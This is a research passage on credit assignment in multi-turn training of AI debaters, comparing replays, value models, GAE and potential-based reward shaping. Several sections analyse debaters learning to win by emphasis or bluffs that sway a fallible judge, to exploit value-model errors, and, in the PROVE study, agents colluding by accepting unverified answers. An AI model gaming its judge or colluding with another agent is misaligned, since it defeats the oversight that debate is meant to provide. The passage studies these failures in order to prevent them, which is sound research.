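Kenton and colleagues use a scheme called "prefix-then-diverge", which needs less compute. For each training problem, the algorithm picks one turn uniformly at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several independent responses at the chosen turn. It continues the debate from each response to a verdict, writing each later turn once. The algorithm updates the model using only the responses at the chosen turn.

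In the two-turn game, half the problems are used to train Alice's solutions and half to train Bob's critiques. Bob's critique is the last turn, so his branches go straight to the judge, and each critique is compared only with other critiques of the same solution. When the algorithm picks Alice's turn, the branches are several complete debates on one question, and the critiques in them aren't used to train Bob. In the three-turn variant, each turn is trained on a third of the problems.

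For a plain policy gradient, updating one random turn gives the same update on average as updating all of them, divided by the number of turns. The scheme therefore changes the noise but not the objective. All the multi-turn runs used it, so their results can't isolate its effect either.

In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) had already branched ordinary conversations at one random turn, with a larger model playing the user. They sampled two replies from the same transcript and showed that the difference between the final rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' values. They also branched at only one turn to save computation.

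### What the replays cost

The cost depends mostly on where the debate branches. For a debate of T turns with k versions of each branched turn, and one continuation per version:

| Scheme | Messages written | With T = 4, k = 8 | Verdicts | Messages that get an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k complete debates, no branching | kT | 32 | 8 | 32 |
| Branch at one random turn (average) | (T − 1)/2 + k(T + 1)/2 | 21.5 | 8 | 8 |
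| Branch at every turn of one debate | T + (k − 1)T(T + 1)/2 | 74 | 29 | 32 |
| Branch again at every turn of every branch | k + k² + … + kᵀ | 4,680 | 4,096 | 4,680 |

Branching a late turn takes fewer messages than branching an early one. Eight versions of the closing take 11 messages, while eight versions of the opening take 32. Branching every branch is only practical for tiny trees like the one in Arnesen, Rein and Michael, which has two versions and one branching debater. If the judge votes eight times per debate, each verdict takes eight judge calls.

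Eight branches from a random turn require generating about two thirds as many messages as eight complete debates, but they provide only a quarter as many to train on. For the same number of generated messages, complete debates therefore provide about 2.7 times as many training messages, so branching has to cut the variance of each update by about that factor to break even.

Replaying a debate from one turn can show what that turn was worth when the earlier turns decide most of the outcome. Suppose half of Alice's solutions are right, and Bob wins 5% of the time against those and 80% of the time against the wrong ones. The variance of his reward is 0.244 over all debates and averages 0.104 when the solution is held fixed, so replaying reduces the variance by a factor of only 2.4. Replaying works better when combined with averaging votes. If the reward is the average of eight votes, and the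 remaining variation comes only from the judge's inconsistency, replaying reduces the variance by a factor of about 12.

Chen and colleagues compared branching with copying the final score to every message, a comparison missing from the debate experiments, but they tested it on a cooperating team. One model wrote a plan, another wrote the solution, and a checker graded the final answer. For each problem, their method tried two plans and four solutions per plan, which gave eight runs from 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for separate runs. It reached 82.8% on a standard mathematics test, against 74.5% for copying the final score to both messages. Across three tests, the difference was smaller, at 90.9% against 88.0%. This is decent evidence that branching can beat copied credit on the same number of runs, but the team had no opponent and no judge to persuade, and a judge would add noise.

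Their measurements also suggest how many replays are enough. For a team of two, ranking the alternatives using four continuations each gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16, and two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. When they split the continuations in half and compared how each half ranked the opening messages, the correlation was 0.64 for the team of two, 0.46 for a four-turn workflow and 0.01 for a chain of ten agents, where the choice of opening message hardly affected the result.

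### Branching in the four-turn example

Suppose the algorithm holds Alice's flawed proof fixed and samples eight critiques. In about 85% of these groups, no critique names the flaw, as before. In a group with one refutation, the expected gap between it and the other seven is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 35. Sampling four continuations per critique instead of one cuts the error to about 18 points but raises the number of messages from 25 to 73. So once Bob has found a refutation, replaying can show fairly quickly that it was worth a lot.

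He still learns emphasis faster, because training reinforces it about 2.5 times as strongly. That imbalance is in the true gradient, which branching doesn't change.

The noise reduction from branching also helps Bob detect the effect of emphasis more than the effect of the refutation. Suppose Alice has two kinds of flawed proof, equally common. Against shaky-looking proofs, Bob wins 60% of the time when he misses the flaw and 95% when he names it. Against polished ones, he wins 20% and 85%, so the overall averages stay at 40% and 90%. With an accurate baseline for each position, branching lowers the number of debates he needs to detect the effect of emphasis from about 380 to about 310. For the refutation, the number goes from about 260 to about 280. It doesn't fall because too few debates contain a refutation, and a better baseline doesn't change that.

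Gao and colleagues' theory has the same limitation. Their guarantee covers only policies whose behaviour the training samples include, and it weakens as the ratio of the desired policy's probability of a message to the current policy's probability grows. If the desired Bob always names the flaw, the ratio is 50 when the current Bob names it in 2% of critiques, and a million when he names it in one critique in a million.

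Branching lets the algorithm choose which turns to branch, an adjustment that copying doesn't naturally provide. Picking the critique 2.5 times as often as the closing would equalise the two pushes. But the designer would have to know in advance that critiques should be picked more often, and with shared weights the combined update would no longer follow the gradient of Bob's win rate.

### A counterfactual without replays

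Some methods make a cheaper comparison. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train small models for a cooperative kind of debate, in which three generators answer a mathematics question and three critics then read the answers and write their own. There is no judge to persuade, because the reward comes from checking the answers. A critic's advantage is

$$A_C=2\,(\text{correct}-\text{acc}_G)+\text{length bonus}$$

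where "correct" is 1 or 0 and acc_G is the fraction of generators that got this question right. If one of the three was right, a correct critic gets +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67, before the length bonus. If all three were right, a correct critic gets nothing and a wrong one gets −2.

Pulici and colleagues' counterfactual advantage subtracts the generators' accuracy, which doesn't depend on what the critic writes. It is therefore an ordinary baseline, which may reduce noise but leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. Their description of it as training critics to improve on the generators instead of merely repeating a right answer reads too much into the formula. The results fit a small effect. The full method raised average accuracy from 39.9% to 41.9%, while critics trained with the usual GRPO advantage reached 41.1%, and the difference between the two methods wasn't statistically significant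 (p = 0.095). The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, compared with 18.5% for the untrained model in the same role.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the team's result with its result without one agent. In adversarial debate, this would mean asking the judge to rule again without Bob's critique. Comparing the two rulings would show whether the critique helped Bob at all, which is useful for checking the judge. It wouldn't help Bob choose between critiques, because every critique of the same proof would be compared with the same ruling made without one.

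### Wasted refutations and a changing opponent

A replay values a turn by what the debaters do next. Suppose Bob names the flaw in turn 2 but then usually spends his closing on a complaint about notation, and the judge rules for him only 45% of the time. The refutation's measured effect falls from 50 percentage points to 5, and its average push falls from 0.0098 to about 0.001. The estimate correctly reflects how little the current Bob gains from naming the flaw, but it is a poor guide to what he could gain with a better closing.

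*Shared Prefixes, Better Credit* (2026) avoids this in cooperative debate by crediting a choice with its best sampled continuation instead of the average. With a wavering judge, that would backfire. A critique that misses the flaw wins 40% of the time, so the best of four continuations is a win 87% of the time. For a refutation with the original 90% chance, the best of four is nearly always a win, so the gap between the two shrinks from 50 points to 13. The best continuation for Bob may also depend on a bad rebuttal that a competent Alice wouldn't make.

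*RTPO* takes a more promising approach, training the last turn first, holding it fixed, and working backwards. In debate, Bob would learn to close, then Alice to rebut, then Bob to criticise, and finally Alice to write proofs. Bob would already know how to follow up a critique when he learned to write one. RTPO improved on other turn-level methods by about 11% on tasks for tool-using agents, but debate complicates the method in two ways. When all turns share one set of weights, training the critique also changes the closing, which should stay fixed. And only 2% of the transcripts that reach Bob's closing contain a refutation, so he gets little practice at following one up unless training deliberately starts from those transcripts.

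Alice's learning changes the measurements too. If she finds a rebuttal that cuts Bob's chance of winning after he names the flaw from 90% to 60%, the refutation's effect drops from 50 points to 20, though the flaw is as real as before. If she stops writing flawed proofs, he has nothing left to refute, which is what debate training is meant to produce. Either way, old measurements go out of date. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their second iteration on pairs from both iterations, so half of its labels recorded how well a speech had done against an earlier opponent. Kenton and colleagues sample new branches from the current model, which avoids this problem but takes more computation.

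Replays can also help tell the three failures apart, because the substituted message doesn't have to come from Bob. A researcher who knows the flaw can write the refutation by hand, insert it as turn 2 and play the debate out many times. If Bob's win rate jumps, the judge rewards refutation, and the problem is either finding the refutation or crediting it. If the rate hardly changes, the researcher can write the closing as well. If that doesn't help either, the problem is probably the judge.

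## What do turn-level credit methods from other multi-turn training offer?

Replays measure a turn's worth by continuing the debate from it many times. A value model estimates the same thing without the extra debates. The model, usually built from a language model, is trained to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. After each debate, the training algorithm moves the model's predictions at every point towards the judge's final verdict. One value model can serve both debaters, because Alice's expected reward is one minus Bob's.

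In the four-turn example, an accurate value model's prediction for Bob rises from 41% to 90% when he names the flaw. He can get credit for that rise even if the judge then rules against him.

### How far to trust the prediction

The standard way to turn predictions into advantages is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the prediction between one of Bob's turns and his next:

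$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

Here h is the transcript just before a turn, V is the value model's prediction, and r is any reward that arrives in between. In debate, r is zero until the verdict, and V is zero after it. The advantage adds later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The full version also has a discount factor for delayed rewards, which can be set to 1 for short debates. λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, a turn's credit depends only on the next prediction. At 1, the predictions in between cancel out and leave R − V(h), the final verdict minus a baseline.

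Suppose Bob names the flaw and loses anyway, which happens in 10% of such debates. His critique gets +0.49 with λ = 0 and −0.41 with λ = 1, and the sign changes at about λ = 0.54. His closing gets the verdict minus the prediction whatever λ is, because only the verdict comes after it. A lower λ can therefore reduce the effect of the judge's inconsistency on early turns, but not on the last one. In the two-turn game of Kenton and colleagues, each debater writes only once, so a turn-level λ has no effect.

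Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate however bad the value model is, while a smaller λ adds bias only if the value model is wrong. For Bob's critique, the trade-off has a simple form:

$$\text{credited effect} = \lambda\,(\text{real effect}) + (1-\lambda)\,(\text{predicted effect})$$

The real effect is how much the critique changes his chance of winning, and the predicted effect is how much it changes the prediction before his closing. Some invented cases, in percentage points:

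| Case | Real effect | Predicted effect | Credit at λ = 0 | Credit at λ = 0.5 | Credit at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value model is accurate | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| It can't tell refutations from quibbles | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 47.5 |
| Alice has learned a new rebuttal that it underrates | 20 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 21.5 |
| The critique only looks like a refutation | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |

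A low λ reduces noise, but there isn't much to gain in this example. Even with a perfect value model and λ = 0, Bob needs about 190 debates to detect the refutation's effect, compared with about 260 for copied credit with his own baseline.

The value model also has to learn that refutations win debates. Estimating Bob's 90% chance of winning to within about 10 points takes roughly nine refutations, or about 450 debates. Unless its earlier training lets it recognise a good refutation, it may need more debates to become useful than it later saves.

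In simulated robot tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that a smaller λ gave faster early progress and a larger λ gave better final performance, which might suggest raising λ during training. For rare refutations in debate, starting high and lowering λ later could be safer, because the value model has learned the least about them at the start.

### Where other agents get a turn-level signal

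Most recent methods for language-model agents come from work on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The methods differ mainly in what they compare a turn with.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a value model with two outputs. One predicts the reward before a whole response, and the other predicts it before each token. The algorithm runs GAE separately on each, then combines them:

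$$A_{\text{token}} = A_{\text{turn}} + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{tok}} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}}\big)$$

The bar denotes the average over the tokens in the response, so the turn's advantage sets the overall credit and the token part only redistributes it within the turn. Without that centring, the success rate on WebShop fell from 72.8% to 55.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, VETTA succeeded on 95.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, which assigns values only to whole turns. The reported spread comes from sampling the trained models three times, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

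Token-level credit is attractive for debate because a long critique may depend on one sentence. VETTA's value model keeps only the first two layers of the original language model, and on chores and shopping tasks it did better than a value model with all 28 layers. But a network that shallow seems much less likely to detect whether a critique of a proof is right than to detect bold text in it, which it can probably do.

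In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use self-play, which is closer to debate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. A turn's credit is the sum of all rewards from that turn to the end of the game, minus the average for that player's role. As they note, this is GAE with λ = 1 and a constant in place of the value model.

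If the only reward is the final result, that sum is the same for every turn, so the method gives every turn the same credit, adjusted by a baseline for each role, much as SPIRAL does. In tic-tac-toe, turns got different credit only because Yuan and colleagues added rewards for brevity and correct formatting. When they replaced turn-level credit with trajectory-level credit, the tic-tac-toe model's score as second player fell from 32.1 to 24.2, but its score as second player in poker, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 3.4 to 28.4. These mixed results are weak evidence for finer credit, and the method wouldn't provide finer credit in a debate with one verdict.

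*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which does not need a value model. GiGPO samples eight attempts at a task and finds moments when the agent was in exactly the same state, such as the same search page. It compares what happened after each action taken there, and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 86.1% under GiGPO and 72.8% under GRPO, using the same number of attempts.

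GiGPO works because agents often return to the same states. Over 65% of the states in the ALFWorld runs recurred. Two debates on the same question diverge as soon as Alice writes different proofs, so the question is usually the only state they share. When no states recur, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Branching rollouts avoid this by creating the repeated state deliberately, but they require generating the continuations.

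Matching states more loosely doesn't obviously help in debate. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, compare each state with all the others, weighted by how similar their wording is. They report 90.6% on ALFWorld for the small model, against 85.2% for GiGPO in their own runs. But a sound proof and a flawed one may differ by a single minus sign, and weighting by shared words would treat them as nearly the same position even though Bob's prospects in them are very different.

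The design in *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful for debate. An agent writes code or web pages with a simulated human partner over up to ten rounds. The model that scores the agent's turns also has access to the reference solution, which the agent never sees. This scoring model is trained on pairs of complete conversations about the same task, and learns to give higher total scores to the turns of the more successful one. The method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other multi-turn methods. In the paper's experiments, the usual design, which attaches a new numerical output to a language model, generalised worse when training data were limited.

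For debates on questions with known answers, the value model could take as input whether Alice's solution is correct. This is a valid baseline because nothing Bob writes can change that fact. In the earlier case where half of Alice's solutions are right, it reduces the variance of Bob's reward as much as replaying from a fixed solution does, without any replays. This isn't possible for questions that nobody can answer, which are the ones debate is ultimately for, but debaters could still train on answerable ones.

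### When even credit beat targeted credit

All these methods assume that it helps to direct credit to the turns that mattered. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested that assumption with a control that the others lack. They used τ²-bench, where an agent handles retail customers' requests through database tools and a program checks the final state of the database. In each of five runs, they collected one batch of attempts by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained several copies on that same batch. The copies differed only in how the algorithm assigned the reward:

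| Reward used in training | Share of required database changes made afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 52.2% |
| Pass or fail | 48.4% |
| Share of database fields correct, same credit for every turn | 56.3% |
| Same advantage, concentrated on turns that made progress | 51.0% |
| Same advantage, concentrated on random turns (four runs) | 51.3% |

The last row is the shuffled-credit control. It concentrates credit just as heavily as the row above it, but removes the information about which turns made progress. If targeting helped, shuffling should have made the result worse. On the four runs with both versions, shuffled credit scored 1.4 points higher than targeted credit, but the 95% interval runs from −7 to +10, so targeting could still have a real benefit. The result is tighter on a second benchmark, the tool-calling test BFCL. Over eight runs, targeted and shuffled credit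 differed by 0.2 points, and both were about 3.5 points worse than even credit.

The proposed explanation is poor coverage, meaning that the targeted version credited too few of the steps that success depended on. In 98% of the retail attempts, all the measurable progress came in one turn, the final write to the database. But success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, most of which only looked up information. For example, an agent has to find an order before it can exchange it, but finding the order doesn't change the database, so the targeted version gave that step no credit.

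To check this, *Coverage, Not Targeting* varied how many turns shared a fixed amount of credit, using a different model on BFCL over 20 runs. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the score by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over all turns. Using about three turns lowered it by 1.7 points, and using every tool call did not lower it. Doubling the learning rate erased the three-turn deficit, so smaller effective updates may explain part of the drop.

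In a synthetic task, targeting performed better only once the checker could separately verify about 80% of the necessary steps. The corresponding figure was about 15% for the retail tasks and 40% for BFCL.

The experiments on real models cover only the first policy update, so they can't show what happens over a full training run. They also use visible progress, such as a change to the database, to judge which turns matter, and this is a poor guide. Looking up an order makes success more likely, so an accurate value model would give it credit even though the database stays the same. The results are therefore good evidence against concentrating credit on visible progress, but weaker evidence about whether estimating each turn's real effect would help.

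It would be easy to make the same mistake in debate by giving all of Bob's credit to the turn that names the flaw. His closing would then get no training, so if he tends to follow a good refutation with a complaint about notation, training would never correct the habit, which cut his chance of winning to 45% in the earlier example.

### What would reconcile the results

GiGPO and VETTA report large gains from finer credit, but both still give credit to every turn. GiGPO adds its comparison to the credit that every turn already receives, and when Feng and colleagues removed that shared credit, performance dropped substantially on all tasks. VETTA gives every turn its own estimate. Both also trained for well over a hundred updates, so small improvements in credit had time to accumulate.

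Reward density matters as well. In the *VETTA* experiments on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, GiGPO beat GRPO by 64% to 29% with sparse rewards but lost by 48% to 61% with denser ones.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison because it tests finer credit in two kinds of task. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, a program can calculate the exact value of each move. Rewards based on those values helped the agent, especially when it had few moves, and GiGPO also helped. On BFCL, where no exact values exist, GiGPO and a method with a value model performed about the same as GRPO under tight limits. Finer credit seems to help when the signal is accurate at each step, but may do nothing or cause harm when the signal is a rough substitute. Debate looks more like BFCL in this respect.

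Giving every turn equal credit, as ordinary GRPO does, also has a drawback. Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after GRPO training, from identical positions. In FrozenLake, the trained model succeeded more often overall but chose the better move in only 42.8% of positions. After a deliberately inserted error, it chose the better move 65.7% of the time, so training had mostly taught it to recover from errors.

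With copied credit, Alice could learn to write worse proofs and rescue them with better rebuttals. That would be bad for debate, because only her opening answer is kept after training. Nobody has shown that this happens in debate, but comparing opening answers before and after training would show whether it does.

A direct test would start from one batch of transcripts and measure each turn's effect with many replays. Researchers could then train separate copies of the model with even credit, replay-based credit, value-model credit and shuffled versions of the last two, and continue each for a full run. If replay-based credit beat its shuffled version, then matching credit to each turn's effect would have helped. If value-model credit did not also beat its shuffled version, the problem would be the value model's predictions.

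### Rewarding a turn for the outcome it controls

The methods described so far divide up one final reward. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives different turns different rewards. In its setting, two agents solve separate tasks over a series of episodes, then check each other's work. Each agent should accept the other's answer only after reading the other's complete work log. In the main condition, the log is too long to send, so the agents should always reject.

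However, the feedback after each episode depends on whether the other agent's answer was correct, which it was about 87% of the time. An agent that follows the rule therefore keeps getting feedback that it was wrong. By the sixth episode, every untrained agent had accepted an answer without the log.

PROVE rewards each kind of turn as follows:

| Turn | Reward |
|---|---|
| Decision with the full log | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
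| Decision without the full log | 0 for rejecting, −1 for accepting |
| Message to the other agent | Average of the rewards for both agents' decisions |
| Private reflection after an episode | Reward for the same agent's next decision |
| Work on the agent's own task | +1 if its answer is correct, −1 if not |

The algorithm then compares each turn with the same turn in other attempts. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Success on the agents' own tasks hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87.0%.

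When the task work was left out of training, 25.0% of episodes were collusive after four updates instead of 8.3%, and task success was 80.8% instead of 86.7%. The same weights do both the solving and the checking, so training only the checking also made the solving worse. Debaters that share weights across roles could have a similar problem if only some of their turns get a useful signal.

Luo and colleagues changed both what the reward measures and how it is divided among turns, and their ablation doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Changing what the reward measures was probably essential, because accepting without evidence was the best strategy under the original feedback. Dividing that reward more precisely would have taught collusion faster.

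Debate has no ready equivalent because Bob writes both his critique and his closing to win the same verdict. Rewarding the critique for identifying a real flaw would require something that can recognise real flaws. PROVE's check is much easier because a program only has to test whether the text of the log appears in the messages. A similar program could check quotations in a debate, for example whether a passage quoted from a story is really in it. It couldn't check whether a mathematical objection is correct, and a debater rewarded for accurate quotation might still quote misleadingly.

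### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

In ALFWorld or on a shopping site, a program eventually checks whether the task succeeded, which exposes wrong predictions. In debate, predictions are compared with the judge's verdict. If the judge favours emphatic closings, an accurate value model learns to predict higher rewards for them. The "real effect" in the GAE formula is also the effect on the verdict, so even λ = 1 reproduces the judge's preferences.

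Better predictions can make this worse. Suppose the algorithm replaces the noisy verdict with the value model's score for the finished transcript. This works like averaging unlimited votes, so Bob can learn from a few debates that emphasis raises his score, long before he learns the value of refutation.

With a low λ, a debater can learn to exploit the value model's mistakes. Suppose Bob writes a critique that raises the prediction by 30 points without changing his chance of winning. At λ = 0, the critique gets credit for all 30 points. His closing then gets less credit because it starts from an inflated prediction, but the reduction is the same whatever he writes there, so on average it doesn't affect what he learns. Nothing discourages the misleading critique until the value model has been trained on enough such debates that ended in defeat.

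As Alice learns, old verdicts go out of date, just as old replays do, and a value model trained on them will have the same error. Agents on a fixed shopping site don't have this problem. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* examined 42 papers in full, and only 7 had methods that address how one agent's actions change another's behaviour.

For short debates, these problems favour using the value model mainly as a baseline, with λ at or near 1. Bob then gets most of the noise reduction from knowing what kind of proof he faces, and prediction errors have little effect on what he learns to write. A lower λ becomes more useful as debates get longer, if the predictions are accurate. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends checking them against actual continuations. In debate, that means replaying a sample of transcripts from just after a refutation, with the current Alice and judge, and comparing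 Bob's win rate with the prediction.

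## What happens to the incentives if the judge scores every turn?

A judge who can name a winner after the last turn can also give a score after each earlier one. Training could then use the judge's scores in place of a value model's estimates, and Bob's critique would receive a reward before he wrote his closing. Whether this helps depends on what the scores mean and how the algorithm adds them up.

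The judge might give each turn a score and have Bob train on the total, which usually changes what Bob learns to do. The judge might instead state a belief after each turn, such as a 40% chance that Bob should win, and Bob would train on how that belief changes. This doesn't have to change what Bob learns, provided the algorithm adds up the changes all the way to the verdict. The designers might also write rewards for each turn into the rules of the debate from the start. That creates a new game, and someone has to show from scratch that honesty is a winning strategy in it.

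### Two debates, scored turn by turn

In one invented variant of the four-turn example, Alice's proof uses a term loosely, and Bob spends turn 2 pressing her to accept a precise definition. The judge takes this for a quibble, and its belief in Bob falls. Alice accepts the definition in turn 3, which looks like a competent reply, and the judge's belief in Bob falls again. Bob's closing then shows that a key step fails under that definition, and he wins. In a second invented variant, Bob bluffs in turn 2 by announcing a fatal error that doesn't exist. The judge believes him until Alice goes through the step. His closing doesn't help, and he loses.

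| Debate | Belief in Bob after turn 1 (Alice's proof) | After turn 2 (Bob's critique) | After turn 3 (Alice's rebuttal) | After turn 4 (Bob's closing) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin, then refute | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.90 | Bob wins (1) |
| Bluff | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Bob loses (0) |

Suppose training uses these numbers as scores and adds up those that follow Bob's turns. The winning refutation gets 0.35 + 0.90 = 1.25, and the losing bluff gets 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30. Adding the verdict with any weight above 0.05 would reverse this order, but summing scores still has a general bias towards early gains. A gain in turn 2 that lasts counts twice, while a gain in turn 4 counts once. If Bob had ten turns, a lasting gain in his first would count ten times. Total scores therefore favour impressing the judge early over making a refutation that needs preparation and so comes late.

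*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), which trains a small Qwen model to persuade a listener over several turns, gives another reason not to reward the level of belief. The persuader would get credit for receptiveness it did nothing to create. If Alice opens with a terrible proof, all of Bob's turns score well whatever he writes. A baseline can remove that part of Bob's reward, since he didn't choose her proof, but it can't remove the extra weight on early gains.

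If the judge instead marks each message out of ten on its own merits, the two debaters' rewards no longer add up to a constant, so Alice and Bob can both get high marks for a well-organised exchange in which nobody finds the flaw.

### Belief changes that run to the verdict

Now suppose that training pays Bob for changes in belief, and counts the verdict as the last change, from the judge's final belief to 1 or 0. With b₁ to b₄ for the beliefs after the four turns and R for the verdict, the changes from Bob's first turn onwards add up to

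$$(b_2-b_1)+(b_3-b_2)+(b_4-b_3)+(R-b_4)=R-b_1$$

The beliefs in the middle cancel, as a value model's predictions do when λ is 1, so the sum contains only the verdict and the starting belief. This corrects the ranking. The pinning debate totals −0.05 − 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = +0.60, and the bluffing debate totals +0.40 − 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40.

Alice's proof set the starting belief before Bob wrote anything, so that belief is an ordinary baseline, and subtracting it leaves Bob's objective as his chance of winning. Similarly, Bob's closing turn is credited with the changes from turn 4 onwards, which add up to R − b₃, or +0.70 after the pinning and −0.60 after the bluff. Alice's opening turn needs a belief from before she writes, based on the question alone. If the algorithm used b₁ for her, it would subtract the gain in the judge's confidence that her proof had produced.

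Summed this way, the judge's running opinion gives Bob no new information about whether pinning was a good idea. It can reduce the noise, but only if it predicts the verdict fairly well. If Bob wins a fraction p of the time and the judge's estimate of that fraction is b, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p) + (b − p)². With p at 41%, an exact estimate gives 0.242 and one that is off by 30 percentage points gives 0.332. A poor running opinion therefore slows learning but doesn't change what Bob eventually learns.

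### Potential-based shaping

The cancellation is a case of a general theorem. Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner, and it has a long record of teaching learners the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation. For a move from situation s to situation s′, add

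$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which is 1 for short debates. Whatever Φ is, the best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it. The condition is necessary too, in that any other kind of extra reward can make a bad policy look best unless one assumes more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that don't have this form.

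The theorem needs care where an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the extra rewards over an episode of N moves and gets

$$U_\Phi = U+\gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

where U is the original return. The starting potential is harmless because no action affects it. The final potential can do damage, since the learner's actions decide where the episode ends. In his counterexample, one ending pays 100 and has a potential of 10, and another pays nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 1, the shaped learner compares 110 with 1,000 and chooses the worthless ending. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops is enough to prevent this.

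For debate, the potential is the judge's belief, and the condition requires training to subtract the last belief when the verdict arrives. Counting the verdict as a change from b₄ does this. An easy mistake is to reward belief changes up to the closing and then add the full verdict, for a total of R + b₄ − b₁. The two example debates would then get 1.50 and 0.10, which is still the right order. If the verdict were sampled with the last belief as its probability, so that Bob won 90% of the time from 0.90, the mistake would only double his objective. But many judges reason at length before they rule, so Bob would get some reward for a closing that raises b₄ even if the judge's deliberation then reversed the increase.

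*Implicit Beliefs* deliberately keeps the listener's final belief in the reward, because its persuader is meant to leave the listener more receptive, and acknowledges that this can change the best policy. The persuader also needs a separate reward for the listener's decision, from +3 for acceptance to −3 for rejection, because a persuader rewarded only for belief could keep making the listener feel better without ever asking for a decision.

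### Equilibria survive, though training may reach a different one

The 1999 theorem covers a single learner, but the argument for honesty in debate concerns an equilibrium between two. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the theorem to multiple learners in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. If the other players' policies are held fixed, shaping changes a player's return by the starting potential, whichever policy that player follows. A player who couldn't gain by switching policies before still can't, so the Nash equilibria (the sets of policies from which nobody gains by switching alone) stay the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves a similar result which, by Grześ's account, lets each player have its own potential. Debate needs separate potentials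 because the judge's belief in Alice is one minus its belief in Bob.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with two simple learners in a coordination game. One player's opening choice leads either to a safe payoff of 9 or to a second stage, where matching choices pay 10 and mismatched choices cost 10. The results were:

| Extra reward | What the learners settled on |
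|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of cases |
| Potentials that favour matching | Matching in 100% |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | The safe payoff, and never matching |
| Plain bonuses that favour mismatching | Mismatching |

The misleading potentials did harm, but they couldn't make mismatching stable. Plain bonuses of 10 for entering the second stage and 30 for mismatching did make it stable, because a mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, against 20 for a match. Potentials can also make mismatching stable if they break the rule about endings. Grześ shows this by stopping the same game as soon as the players reach an outcome and giving the mismatch a large potential, which makes mismatching an equilibrium.

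These were tiny games with table-based learners, so the percentages don't carry over to language models, but the warning about endings does because it follows from arithmetic. A debate with a badly designed bonus could have an equilibrium in which both sides optimize for the judge's running opinion, and further training would not get them out of it.

### When each turn gets only its own change

Summing to the verdict is safe, but it loses most of the benefit of turn-by-turn scoring, since the credit for Bob's critique still isn't known until the debate ends. The tempting alternative is to credit each turn only with the change it makes in the judge's belief. This is the λ = 0 case of the advantage formula, with each message as one step and the judge's belief as the value model.

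Scoring every turn gives both of Bob's opening moves the wrong sign. He loses 0.05 for pinning Alice to a definition and gains 0.40 for the bluff. Counting Alice's reply as well changes these scores to −0.10 and +0.20, so the signs are still wrong. If later changes also get some weight, both signs are correct once λ exceeds about 0.74. In a longer debate, Bob could bluff, let Alice refute the bluff and then bluff again, gaining 0.40 each time even though the judge's belief showed no net change. Early work on shaping had the same problem. As Grześ recalls, learners kept returning to a place that gave a bonus because there was no penalty for leaving it.

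The problem is that the judge's score measures who seems right so far, not who is likely to win. If b₂ were an accurate forecast of the verdict, given how Alice and Bob usually continue, crediting each turn with the change in the score would be right on average. A forecaster who had seen many debates would raise Bob's score when he got Alice to commit to a definite answer, and would hardly change it for a bluff that Alice usually exposes. Asking the judge "who will you vote for at the end?" would help a bit, but a good answer requires knowing how these particular debaters play, which is what a value model is trained to learn.

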